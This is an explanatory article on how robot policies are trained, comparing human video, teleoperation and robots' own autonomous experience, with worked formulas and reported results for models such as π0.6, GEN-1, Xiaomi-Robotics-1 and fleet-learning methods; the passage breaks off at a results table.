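# When robots might learn mostly from the physical world, and what that would mean for safety

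## Ways a robot can learn, and what "mostly from physical interaction" means

Robot learning means using machine learning to teach robots skills such as grasping, folding or pouring, instead of programming each movement. Industrial robots have repeated programmed motions since the early 1960s, which works very well as long as every part arrives in the same place. Learned skills are meant to work even when a shirt is crumpled or a box lies at an angle.

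Most current systems are built around a robot policy, a trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements. Much of the model's knowledge comes from outside robotics, from internet text, images and video, and increasingly from footage of people at work. This raises the question of when, if ever, robots will learn mostly from physical interaction, and what accidents and misuse would come with that. The answer depends heavily on what counts as physical interaction and how one measures "mostly".

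### How a model folds a box

The American company Physical Intelligence has tried its models on a packaging job from a real factory. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot folds a flat cardboard sheet into a box, sticks on a label and puts the box in its place in a crate, all within 600 seconds. The robot has two arms with simple grippers, a camera on each wrist and a third camera between the arms.

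A vision-language-action model controls the arms. It is a robot policy built on a model of images and text, with an added part that outputs movements. It takes in the current camera images, the positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction. The model first produces the next sub-step in words ("pick up the coffee cup", in a café task) and then a short run of motor commands, called an action chunk. The arms take 50 commands a second, so a box that uses its full ten minutes needs 30,000. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's later model, in which a chunk holds 50 commands and the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the model computes a new chunk from fresh images. About 4 billion of that model's 5 billion parameters come from Gemma 3, Google's open model of images and text. A separate "action expert" of 860 million parameters generates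 the movements.

A training example is one moment from a recording: the pictures, joint positions and instruction at that moment, and the commands that followed. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, set out the error calculation for LingBot-VLA, a model for two-armed robots. Call the 50 recorded commands A and the observation O. The training program draws random noise ε and a number s between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

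Aₛ = sA + (1 − s)ε

The model v receives the blend, the observation and s. Its task is to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording, which is A − ε. The error is the squared distance between its output and that direction, averaged over many examples:

L = E ‖ v(Aₛ, O, s) − (A − ε) ‖²

Suppose the recorded angle for one joint is 0.8 radians, the noise is 0.2 and s is one half. The model receives 0.5, and the correct output is 0.6. If it outputs 0.4, the squared error is 0.04. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then shifts each parameter slightly to reduce this error, and repeats this over a very large number of recorded moments. When the robot is at work, there is no recording to compare with. The model starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted direction in a few steps (five in π0.7) to reach a usable set of commands.

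Starting from noise helps because people fold boxes in different ways. One worker starts with the left flap and another with the right. A model that had to give a single best guess would tend towards the average of the two, and the gripper would close on the empty space between the flaps. A model that starts from noise can end up at either flap.

The formula measures how far the robot's actions are from the recording, so whether the finished box holds together affects training only through the choice of recordings.

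### Five sources of training data

Internet text and video are the training data furthest from the robot's own actions, and they influence the policy mostly through the image-and-text model it is built on. They cost a robotics company little because someone else has already gathered them. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable text and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) puts the largest robot datasets at about a million episodes, each recording one task from start to finish, though some companies' private collections are now much larger. Text and web video don't include motor commands or forces, and no one judges whether a task succeeded, since the model is trained to predict the next word of the text. They still seem to help. Physical Intelligence's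 *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's robot could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. The company found only two air-fryer episodes in its own recordings, and it credits a mixture of robot data and web pretraining (broad first training on a large mixed dataset).

In simulation, the robot and the cardboard exist only in software. Attempts take computing time and the labour of building the scenes, but nothing breaks. Success is easy to judge because the program tracks the exact position of every flap. However, real flattened boxes stick together and bend, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that simulations often miss this sort of complexity and need extensive real data for calibration. Wu and colleagues report that their best model succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time on a simulated benchmark and about 17 percent of the time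 on a hundred tasks with real robots. The tasks differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of what simulation leaves out, but it is a reason not to treat simulated scores as real-world scores.

Human-recorded data is collected without a robot, from people who do physical tasks while wearing a head camera or gloves, or while holding a gripper. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an investigation for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, found garment workers who earn an extra 10 yuan an hour (about $1.50) for wearing a camera at their sewing machines. Such data sells for roughly 100 to 300 yuan an hour, but a usable hour may cost more. An unnamed industry expert in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put capture at about 100 yuan and preparation for training at another 500 to 700, which would remove most of the price advantage over data from robots. This is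 a single estimate, and the amount of processing varies with the buyer. Video also does not record how hard a finger presses, and a human hand is built differently from a gripper. At this stage, success means that a reviewer accepts the footage. When 易 filmed half an hour of table-wiping and similar chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through the task while the robot records data from its cameras and joints, so the recorded movements are ones that this robot can make. 易 gives a price of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The South China Morning Post, reporting from a Shanghai data factory run by the robot maker Agibot, gives prices of up to several hundred yuan, which fits the lower part of that range. Teleoperation is expensive because every hour requires both a robot and a person. The operators often cannot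 feel what the gripper touches, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record ends up being useful. People also judge the recordings. For each test task and robot platform, Wu and colleagues collected 150 recordings, kept the best 130 by completion, smoothness and adherence to the instructions, and had reviewers check the videos.

Autonomous experience is the record of a robot's own attempts, with the robot choosing the actions. It is the only one of the five that contains the policy's own mistakes on real objects and what happened next. But a weak policy mostly produces failures, and a robot gathers data only about the situations its current policy leads it into. This data has no standard hourly price. Collecting it takes robot time, wears out the hardware, and requires people to put the cardboard back and judge whether the box came out right. In the work of Amin and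 colleagues, human raters decided which episodes had succeeded. An expert also watched some attempts and took over when the robot was about to make a serious mistake. An episode with such an intervention mixes two kinds of data. It is sensible to classify each part by who was choosing the actions, so the seconds under the expert's control count as teleoperation.

### Imitation, and learning from outcomes

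Training a policy to reproduce recorded actions, as in the box example, is imitation learning. Its best-known weakness is that small errors can compound, because the recordings cover only situations that the demonstrator got into. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces this weakness to work from 1988. If the robot's first crease lands two millimetres off, the next picture shows a sheet slightly unlike any in the data. The next command is then a little worse, and the sheet ends up even less like anything the model has trained on.

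How bad this gets depends on whether errors add up or multiply. A new error of 0.1 millimetres at each of 150 steps adds up to 15 millimetres, while a single error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 5 percent at every step reaches about 150 millimetres. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can multiply even in systems that look harmless, when actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. When a model picks from a finite list of tokens, as a language model does, the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. This difference is one reason to doubt that the recipe for language models will work unchanged for robots. In unstable systems, where small disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the error.

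These are worst cases. The same work shows that plain imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough, and the task itself can be more stable, since a sheet of cardboard on a table mostly stays where it is. Action chunks, in which the policy decides once every k steps, also help. The benefit comes from predicting the demonstrator's action from an earlier state, presumably because that state carries less of the policy's own recent error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that decide at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did about as well as chunking, so the benefit cannot come from making fewer decisions, which was the usual explanation. Over H steps, chunking reduces the worst-case growth from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of 50, it falls from about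 10³⁰ to 2,601. The growth is still exponential, and a box takes 30,000 commands, far more than any chunk contains.

There is also a ceiling. Amin and colleagues point out that a policy which imitates can at best match its demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task and updates its behavior based on the outcome, instead of comparing its actions with a recording. In the method of Amin and colleagues, the robot tries to build the box and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for each time step and many points for a failure. A second model learns to predict how many points the robot has yet to lose, which in a successful attempt is the number of steps left. If it predicts 400 steps left at one moment and 300 steps left 50 steps later, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the action scores an advantage of +50.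 The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with each action's advantage labeled positive or negative. At work, the robot runs with the label set to positive. Robots have already used this method to improve at box assembly by learning from their own attempts.

How a robot learns is separate from where its data comes from. π0.7 learns by imitation, but some of what it imitates is data that robots collected autonomously after being trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning in a simulator, by contrast, involves no physical contact. Learning "from physical interaction" therefore has to be defined by where the data came from.

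### Three readings of "mostly"

The phrase can mean any of these:

1. Most training hours record real physical action by anyone, human or robot.
2. Most training hours come from robots, whoever is steering.
3. Most training hours come from robots acting on their own.

Each test is stricter than the one before. GEN-1, a model from the American company Generalist, passes only the first. It was trained on half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, plus about one hour of robot data per task. LingBot-VLA, which was trained on around 20,000 hours of teleoperation, passes the first two tests but fails the third because a person chose the robot's movements.

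All three count hours, which are a crude unit. Text has no duration, so an hour count leaves out the text from which the underlying model learned what a box is. Repetition also inflates the total. Zhongyu Li, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that one video repeated a hundred thousand times may add up to a hundred thousand hours but adds hardly any useful information.

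Comparing data sources by the training computation spent on them tends to favour text and images. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model in which robot training changes only the part that outputs actions. The large backbone processes the robot data once, and training then reuses its stored outputs. Even if all the data in that stage came from robots acting alone, most of the computation behind the finished model would still have gone into its earlier training on other material.

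Another way to measure what a data source adds is to leave it out, retrain, and see how much performance drops. Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, trained on more than 400,000 hours of human first-person video, together with gripper demonstrations and teleoperation. According to 易, average progress on 72 tasks was 50 percent with none of the human video and 70 percent with all of it. The video probably accounts for most of the training hours, but the model achieved most of that progress without it. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues instead removed the autonomous episodes and found worse results on every task they compared, including box building, with the largest loss in successes per hour.

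Contributions measured this way do not add up to 100 percent. Removing the speed and quality labels also hurt π0.7 on every task, because the model uses those labels to distinguish good episodes from bad ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from the data and the labels together. Credit is also hard to assign because the robots that produced the best autonomous episodes had started from human demonstrations.

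From here on, "the transition" means the third reading, in which more than half of the hours of data used to train leading robot policies record robots choosing their own actions in the physical world. The total includes both pretraining and later task-specific training. We count hours because companies publish that figure most often, and we use the third reading because it matters most for safety. A person chooses a teleoperated robot's movements, and recording a seamstress with a head-mounted camera involves no robot. But a robot that learns from its own attempts has to carry out actions that no one has demonstrated, on real objects and sometimes near people, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

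## The view that recordings of people will supply most of the data

Several robotics companies now expect most training data to come from people who wear cameras or hold grippers while they work. Robots would supply data only for the final step of training. If these companies are right, the transition may never come, because robots could get very good at physical work while nearly all their training hours still came from recordings of people.

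The first argument for this view is that recordings of people are more plentiful than robot data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts all public robot data at about 20,000 hours. A single public release of first-person factory video, Egocentric-100K, holds about 100,000 hours from 14,228 workers. Even a low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000. People also get more done in an hour than a remote-controlled arm does. In the *HumanScale* samples, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data.

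On this view, pretraining should cover as many objects, rooms and movements as possible, and recordings of people are well suited to that. Post-training then teaches the model how one particular robot moves, which proponents think requires only a little robot data.

### From a hand movement to a robot command

The most direct way to record a person for robot training is to give the person a robot's gripper. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, uses a design from *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It is a 3D-printed pincer with soft fingers, a trigger and a wide-angle GoPro camera. The gripper costs $73 in parts, and the camera and its accessories cost another $298.

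When someone uses the gripper to put a cup on a saucer, for example, the camera films the scene while its built-in motion sensor records acceleration and rotation. Software combines the video and sensor readings to work out the gripper's position and orientation at each moment. Printed markers on the fingers show how far apart the fingers are. This produces a list of gripper poses and finger spacings, timed to the video, which replaces the recorded commands in imitation learning.

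A position in a café means nothing to a robot in a laboratory, so the training data expresses each future pose relative to the current one. If T₀ is the gripper's pose now and Tᵢ its pose i steps later, the action to imitate is

aᵢ = T₀⁻¹ Tᵢ

A relative pose might be "ten centimetres forward, tilted slightly left", wherever the table stands. On the cup task, the policy of Chi and colleagues succeeded in all 20 trials with relative poses. With poses in fixed coordinates, it succeeded in 5 of 20, probably because of small calibration errors.

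The robot then has the same fingers, and the same camera in the same place, so its view looks almost identical to the recordings. If the robot's position is known, a program can also discard recorded movements that its arm could not make. The last correction is for the delay in a robot's cameras and motors, which a person's hand doesn't have. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5 to 57.5 percent.

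Recording cup demonstrations this way was more than three times as fast as teleoperation and about half as fast as using bare hands. The teleoperator used a 3D mouse, though, and a rig with a copy of the robot's arms would probably have narrowed the gap. Portability may matter more than speed. Three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 places within 12 person-hours. A policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two new locations, where a policy trained only on laboratory recordings never succeeded.

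Footage of bare hands needs a further step, because software has to estimate the hand's pose from the picture. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, turn the distance d between thumb and index finger into a gripper opening g:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

with g limited to values between 0 and 1. If the fingertips are 1 centimetre apart when closed and 9 when open, a gap of 5 centimetres becomes a half-open gripper. This is cheap, and it works on video that people shot for other reasons, but every error in the hand tracking ends up in the training data.

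### GEN-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1

GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026, is the best commercial evidence for the view. None of its half a million hours of pretraining data came from robots, so in the hour or so of robot data for each task the model had to learn both the task and the robot's body. Generalist reports these success rates:

| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 (previous model) | No pretraining |
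|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

Generalist chose the tasks and measured the results itself. The averages are the means of the three rows, so they rest on very few tasks, and the company acknowledges that some others it tried did not reach 99 percent. It also ran the robots for long stretches without intervention, including an impressive 200 boxes in a row, though a robot that failed 1.5 percent of the time would manage such a run about once in twenty tries.

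The comparison between the last two columns is more informative because it sets GEN-0 against the same kind of model without pretraining. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is therefore a fair estimate of what the recordings contributed. The further rise to 99 percent reflects more data, but also more computing power, better algorithms and reinforcement learning, so some of it came from robots' own attempts.

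The company's next model reduces the robot's share further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that had been in pretraining for over eight months. A person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then attempts the task with no further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten tasks, and 83 percent of the time after ten steps of gradient descent on five minutes of data. The tasks were short and simple, and Generalist calls the success rates modest. In mid-November GEN-1.5 was still the newest model on Generalist's home page.

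Xiaomi used a similar method with more robot data, and disclosed more about it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes pretraining on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, which Xiaomi (2026) says span more than 1,700 scenarios. People could not have labelled that much by hand, so the company cut the recordings into clips of equal length and had an AI model describe what changed in each one, which took about two weeks.

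Post-training added about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots in real homes. That is far more than GEN-1's post-training used, but the aim was also harder, since the robot had to follow instructions in rooms it had no data from. Across all of training, robots still supplied less than a tenth of the hours, but their influence was greater than that share suggests because Xiaomi drew 85 percent of its post-training samples from its own robot data.

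To measure what the recordings added, Xiaomi pretrained versions of the model on 2,500 to 20,000 hours of them and gave each version the same post-training. On four household chores in unfamiliar rooms, the success rate rose from 26 percent with no such pretraining to 53 percent with 2,500 hours and 75 percent with 20,000. With 20,000 hours, models of roughly 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters succeeded 61, 75 and 79 percent of the time, respectively.

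Xiaomi concludes that data is the main bottleneck, because more data reduced the error in predicted movements by more than a larger model did. The robot trials don't clearly support this. Beyond the first 2,500 hours, each doubling of the data added about 7 points to the success rate, while each doubling of the model added about 9. The tests also stopped at a fifth of the full dataset, so the value of the other 80,000 hours can only be extrapolated.

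Xiaomi's pretrained model learned new tasks quickly. With under ten hours of data per task on average, it succeeded 75 percent of the time at packing phones, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing boxes, while Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 succeeded 40 percent of the time. With four times as much data, Xiaomi's model rose to 85 percent and π0.5 to 53 percent. Each task had only ten trials, and Xiaomi's printer score fell from 70 to 60 percent with the extra data, so small differences mean little.

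In simulation, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first on four benchmarks. It completed 57.4 percent of tasks on RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen chores, where the previous best was 46.6 percent. It also led RoboDojo, which tests precision and memory as well, with 13.9 percent. By November, the comparison in *Open-HumanWAM* listed a different model, DM0.5, at about 18 percent on RoboDojo, and still listed Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as Xiaomi's entry.

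### When human video carries over to a robot

A handheld gripper is already much like a robot's hand. Footage of bare hands is a harder test, and an important one because most of the world's footage is of this kind. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) examined when such footage helps. The team, from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, filmed people for three to five hours per task and mixed the footage with robot data from similar tasks. Adding this footage raised the success rate for tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 percent, and for tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 percent. Accuracy at sorting eggs by colour, which no robot recording showed, rose from 57 to 78 percent.

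These gains depended on what the model had learned from robots beforehand. The team varied how many combinations of scene and task the robot pretraining covered. Human video did not help when pretraining covered none or a quarter of the combinations, but it clearly helped when pretraining covered three quarters or more. In the model's internal representations, human and robot scenes formed separate clusters after narrow pretraining and overlapped after broad pretraining.

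This result seems to count against the view, because broad robot experience had to come first, but the experiment used only 14 hours of human video, and used it late in training. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues instead pretrained a model on 50,000 hours of human video and no robot data. They have published the whole dataset, about 40,700 hours of which is internet video. After 50 robot demonstrations per task, the model succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts at four real tasks, including stacking paper cups and folding towels, compared with 57.5 percent without the human video. When the tablecloth or the lighting changed, the success rate was 67.5 percent with the human video (27 of 40 attempts) and 2.5 percent without it (one of 40). Pretraining can evidently work without robot data if there is enough human video.

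Training a model to predict hand movements as well as video improved its performance in a simulated test with unfamiliar backgrounds. A model trained only to predict video succeeded 13 percent of the time, while one also trained to predict hand movements for about half of the same footage succeeded 35 percent of the time.

*Open-HumanWAM* also compares human and robot data hour for hour. In a similar test, 5,000 hours of human data led to 52.3 percent success, compared with 45.6 percent for 5,000 hours of robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human data led to 48.2 percent, although robot data did slightly better when each source was limited to 100 hours. *HumanScale* reports a similar pattern. On tasks absent from post-training, the error kept falling as the amount of human video increased, while more robot data brought no consistent gain. The two papers share a lead author and much of their team,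 and Ma and colleagues call the *HumanScale* results preliminary.

The comparison may also reflect the variety of the data more than whether a person or a robot did the moving. The robot data came largely from a limited set of workstations with scripted tasks, while the human video came from a wide range of places. Data from a fleet of robots working in thousands of homes would not be limited in this way.

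Human data does not always help much once a model has plenty of robot data. In *Open-HumanWAM*, adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success on 20 real tasks without task-specific training only from 20.0 to 30.5 percent. Dyna Robotics has used the most human data, training its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the average score on 14 tasks after robot post-training rose from 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video to 28 percent with 10,000, 45 percent with 100,000 and 53 percent with a million. The score for turning a lockbox key stayed at zero until the last increase, then jumped to 90 percent. Generalist's results for GEN-0 and *EgoScale* (2026) also show steady improvement with more data, but an average near 50 percent after a thousandfold increase still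 leaves a lot for robot post-training to improve.

### Fingers, force and the robot's own mistakes

Part of the problem is that some movements transfer much better than others. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) held the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicted wrist position fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently. The team suspects that human and robot hands differ too much, and that hand tracking is too inaccurate, for fine movements to carry over. The success rate in simulation rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one type of model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for another. Each test had 240 attempts, so these gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes, and chance could account for either one on its own.

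Force is harder still to capture, because ordinary video doesn't record it. People who hold this view reply that force can be recorded too. The soft fingers of the 2024 gripper bend when they squeeze, so the finger width already indirectly reflects grip force. *RUMI* (2026) presents a handheld gripper with haptic feedback and cites recent devices that record touch, such as ViTaMIn and exUMI. Generalist says that people wearing its devices move faster and more fluidly than teleoperators, who often get no force feedback.

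This reply works for data that people have yet to record, but not for internet video, which accounts for the huge totals. Recording with special equipment captures more of what a robot needs, but it is less convenient than using free footage of ordinary life, and that convenience helped make human data attractive. Kareer and colleagues avoided handheld devices because such devices encumber people and make it difficult to work naturally.

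The more serious problem is that recordings of people lack the mistakes a robot will make, and errors can compound in imitation learning. A person may fumble a cup, but not in the way a particular policy will. Demonstrators can include some recoveries on purpose. For a dishwashing task, Chi's team squirted more ketchup onto the plate partway through and recorded the second cleaning. Generalist reports that GEN-1 recovers in ways well outside its training data, for example by using its other hand to regrasp a washer that had been knocked out of place, though the company concedes that such improvisation can at times be a liability.

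The other answer is to have the robot learn from its own mistakes only in the final training step, as Generalist did when it used reinforcement learning on GEN-1. This answer accepts that robots need autonomous experience, but not that they need a lot of it. At one robot-hour per task, Generalist would have to teach half a million tasks before its robot data matched its recordings of people. But robots that do paid work generate hours of data whether or not anyone planned to train on it. Two months after GEN-1, Generalist wrote that data from real businesses "drives the next generation" of its models.

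## The view that robots will learn mainly from their own work

If robots record everything they do at work, they could eventually produce more data than people with cameras do, and the data would show the robots' own grippers and mistakes. Some researchers therefore expect robots to learn mainly from ordinary work. Amin and colleagues call autonomous experience "potentially the largest source of data". In their account, demonstrations define a new behaviour, corrections refine it, and practice makes it fast and reliable. If they are right about how much data autonomous experience will provide, robots will come to learn mostly from the physical world.

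### The argument against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes the best-known argument for real robot data in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". He compares simulation, videos of people and handheld grippers, all substitutes for data from real robots, to a spork, which replaces both a spoon and a fork but does neither job well. A person has to decide how each substitute corresponds to the robot, for example with a rule that converts the gap between thumb and finger into a gripper opening. The robot benefits only in cases where the rule holds and the model treats the substitute and the real thing alike. As models improve, they get better at telling a hand from a gripper, so there are fewer such cases. Developers can hide the difference from the model, but this also removes information it could have used. Levine would still use such data as a supplement, once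 a model has plenty of experience with real robots.

The experiments with human video only partly fit this argument. Kareer and colleagues found that human video helped only after broad training on robot data, as Levine would expect. But the broader training made human and robot scenes look more alike inside the model, whereas we would expect them to become less alike if the argument were right. And the model that Ma and colleagues pretrained without any robot data still gained 30 percentage points from human video.

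Another objection, from one of Levine's readers, was that hardly anyone doubts the value of real data, and the open question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, builds most of their skill in drills before facing strong opponents. Another reader argued that a five-fingered robot hand is more like a human hand than like a gripper, so human video may become a better substitute for robot data as robots get better hands. Both objections seem fair. Levine's argument also doesn't show that robots will learn mainly from their own work, because teleoperation produces real robot data too.

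In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a more general case for autonomous experience. They argue that AI systems are using up the most valuable human data and will come to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. Robots can't copy this directly, because a computer can check a proof very quickly, while a robot can take ten minutes to handle one box. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience can go only as fast as the world responds, and suggest that this could slow AI self-improvement.

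Google tried to teach robots this way years ago, with groups of arms that practised picking things up. Its QT-Opt system learned from over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). A successor in 2021 extended the method to several tasks, and a 2023 project used a fleet of mobile robots to sort waste in office buildings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning while Deploying* that QT-Opt and its successor mostly learned short movements, and largely from scratch. A robot that starts from scratch fails in many of its attempts. The newer methods start with a policy that can already do much of the task, so a few hundred attempts can visibly improve it.

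### Recap: labelling actions by how well they turned out

Recap is the method that Physical Intelligence's box-folding robot used to learn from its own attempts. For each moment t, it calculates the advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps, with N = 50 during practice:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here r is the points won or lost at each step, and V(o) is a second model's estimate of the points still to come after observation o. For the box robot that went from 400 predicted steps left to 300 in 50 steps, the formula gives −50 − 300 + 400 = +50.

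This calculation matters most when the effects of a mistake show up late. Suppose the robot grasps the handle of an espresso machine's filter at a bad angle and, as a result, fails to insert it. If V has learned what bad grasps lead to, it drops at the moment of the grasp, so the calculation attributes the failure to the grasp rather than the insertion.

In training, an action gets the positive label only if A exceeds a threshold, except that human corrections always get it. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the new data passed. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot was already reliable but slow, so they let only about 10 percent pass. After each round of practice, the team retrains from the original pretrained model, because repeatedly training the latest version might let errors build up.

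The results are good for a method that needs so little new data. On the diverse laundry and espresso tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Success rates were at least 90 percent on every task except diverse laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

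For T-shirts and shorts, the team ran two rounds of 300 attempts each on four robots, without any human corrections. Successes per hour rose by 50 percent. Boxes were harder, and throughput fell after the first round before doubling after the second. Each of those rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with an expert ready to step in. In a separate test, the robot had to fold one shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

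Expert corrections could not have produced all of these results. Amin and colleagues explain that an expert who takes over from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve finer qualities such as speed. They also tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods on the same laundry data, and both produced far fewer successes per hour than Recap.

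However, there was far less practice than demonstration. If no attempt ran past its ten-minute limit, the two rounds of box practice together took at most 320 robot-hours, while the pretraining data contained tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

### Learning While Deploying: shifting the policy toward better actions

Recap works in batches. The robots practise, the developers retrain the model, and the robots practise again. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues, most of them at AgiBot, published a method that trains a single policy for eight tasks and updates it while the robots are working.

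Training starts with stored data: demonstrations, successes and failures of older policies, and recordings in which people deliberately explored how things go wrong. A model called a critic uses this data to learn a score Q(s, a) for taking action chunk a in situation s. The only reward is 1 point for finishing the task. To pass this credit back to earlier actions, training moves each chunk's score toward the value of the situation it led to.

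That value is hard to estimate because robots in the same situation may have done very different things. A second model learns the spread of scores for the actions recorded in a situation. The training target uses a point in that spread that is close to the middle on average but lower when the scores are widely scattered, which makes the critic's estimates more cautious where the evidence is weaker. When the team used a single number instead of the spread, the final score on the long tasks dropped from 0.91 to 0.78.

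The policy then moves toward this target:

π\*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

π_β is the policy learned from demonstrations, π\* is the improved policy, and λ sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose π_β is equally likely to choose either of two chunks, which have scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With λ = 0.3, the better chunk becomes e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. With λ = 0.1, it becomes about 20 times as likely. A chunk that π_β would never choose stays at zero whatever its score, which keeps the robot close to behaviour that people have shown it.

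The formula describes the goal, but a policy that turns noise into movements can't reach it by reweighting a list of options. Wang and colleagues calculate which small change to a finished action would raise its score most, then convert that change into a correction for each step between noise and action. This avoids sending the training signal back through the whole chain of steps, which is unstable and takes a lot of computation.

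The team then ran 16 two-armed robots for four hours and collected about 60 hours of data. Four robots restocked groceries, and three worked on each of the long tasks: brewing Gongfu tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. All the robots received the new policy every 50 training steps. The average score across the eight tasks was 0.76 after imitation alone, 0.88 after training on the stored data, and 0.95 after the four hours of work. On the long tasks, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and then to 0.91. The team's own version of Recap averaged 0.85, as did a method that added human corrections.

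The 0.95 is a success rate for the groceries, but for the long tasks it is an average over steps, with half a point for a step that needed a retry or had a small flaw. It therefore doesn't mean that 95 percent of jobs were done right. A robot with a 91 percent chance at each of seven independent steps would get through all seven only about 52 percent of the time. The improvement is still large, because every method was scored the same way.

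### Collective Experience Learning: using failures to choose what to copy

The largest test so far came in October 2026 from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used up to 96 robots and a simpler method, with no critic and no advantages. They call the general approach Collective Experience Learning. It works as follows:

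1. The robots attempt the task, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful runs go into a shared pool.
2. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show only the aftermath.
3. It searches the pool for stretches that look similar, based on the camera images and joint positions. It keeps the ten best matches and usually adds a second of recording on either side of each.
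4. Actions in these stretches gain priority, and the policy trains on them more often. It never copies the failed actions.

Each action chunk starts with a priority w of 0.5. After each search, the program multiplies w by 0.88 and adds the share of the chunk that lies inside a matching stretch. After one search, a new chunk that lies fully inside a match rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while one outside every match drops to 0.44. The policy then trains on the first about three times as often as on the second. If robots keep dropping the lid of a phone box, successful lid placements soon make up more of the training.

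The results depended heavily on what the policy copied. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method succeeded 86.7 percent of the time. When the policy instead copied all of the fleet's successes equally, it succeeded 64.2 percent of the time, below the 79.2 percent it started with. Removing the extra second around each match also lowered success, to 57.5 percent.

The team tested each policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had not collected any training data:

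| Task | Robots in training | Before fleet learning | After fleet learning | Recap, one round | Human teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
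| Average | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 80.7% |

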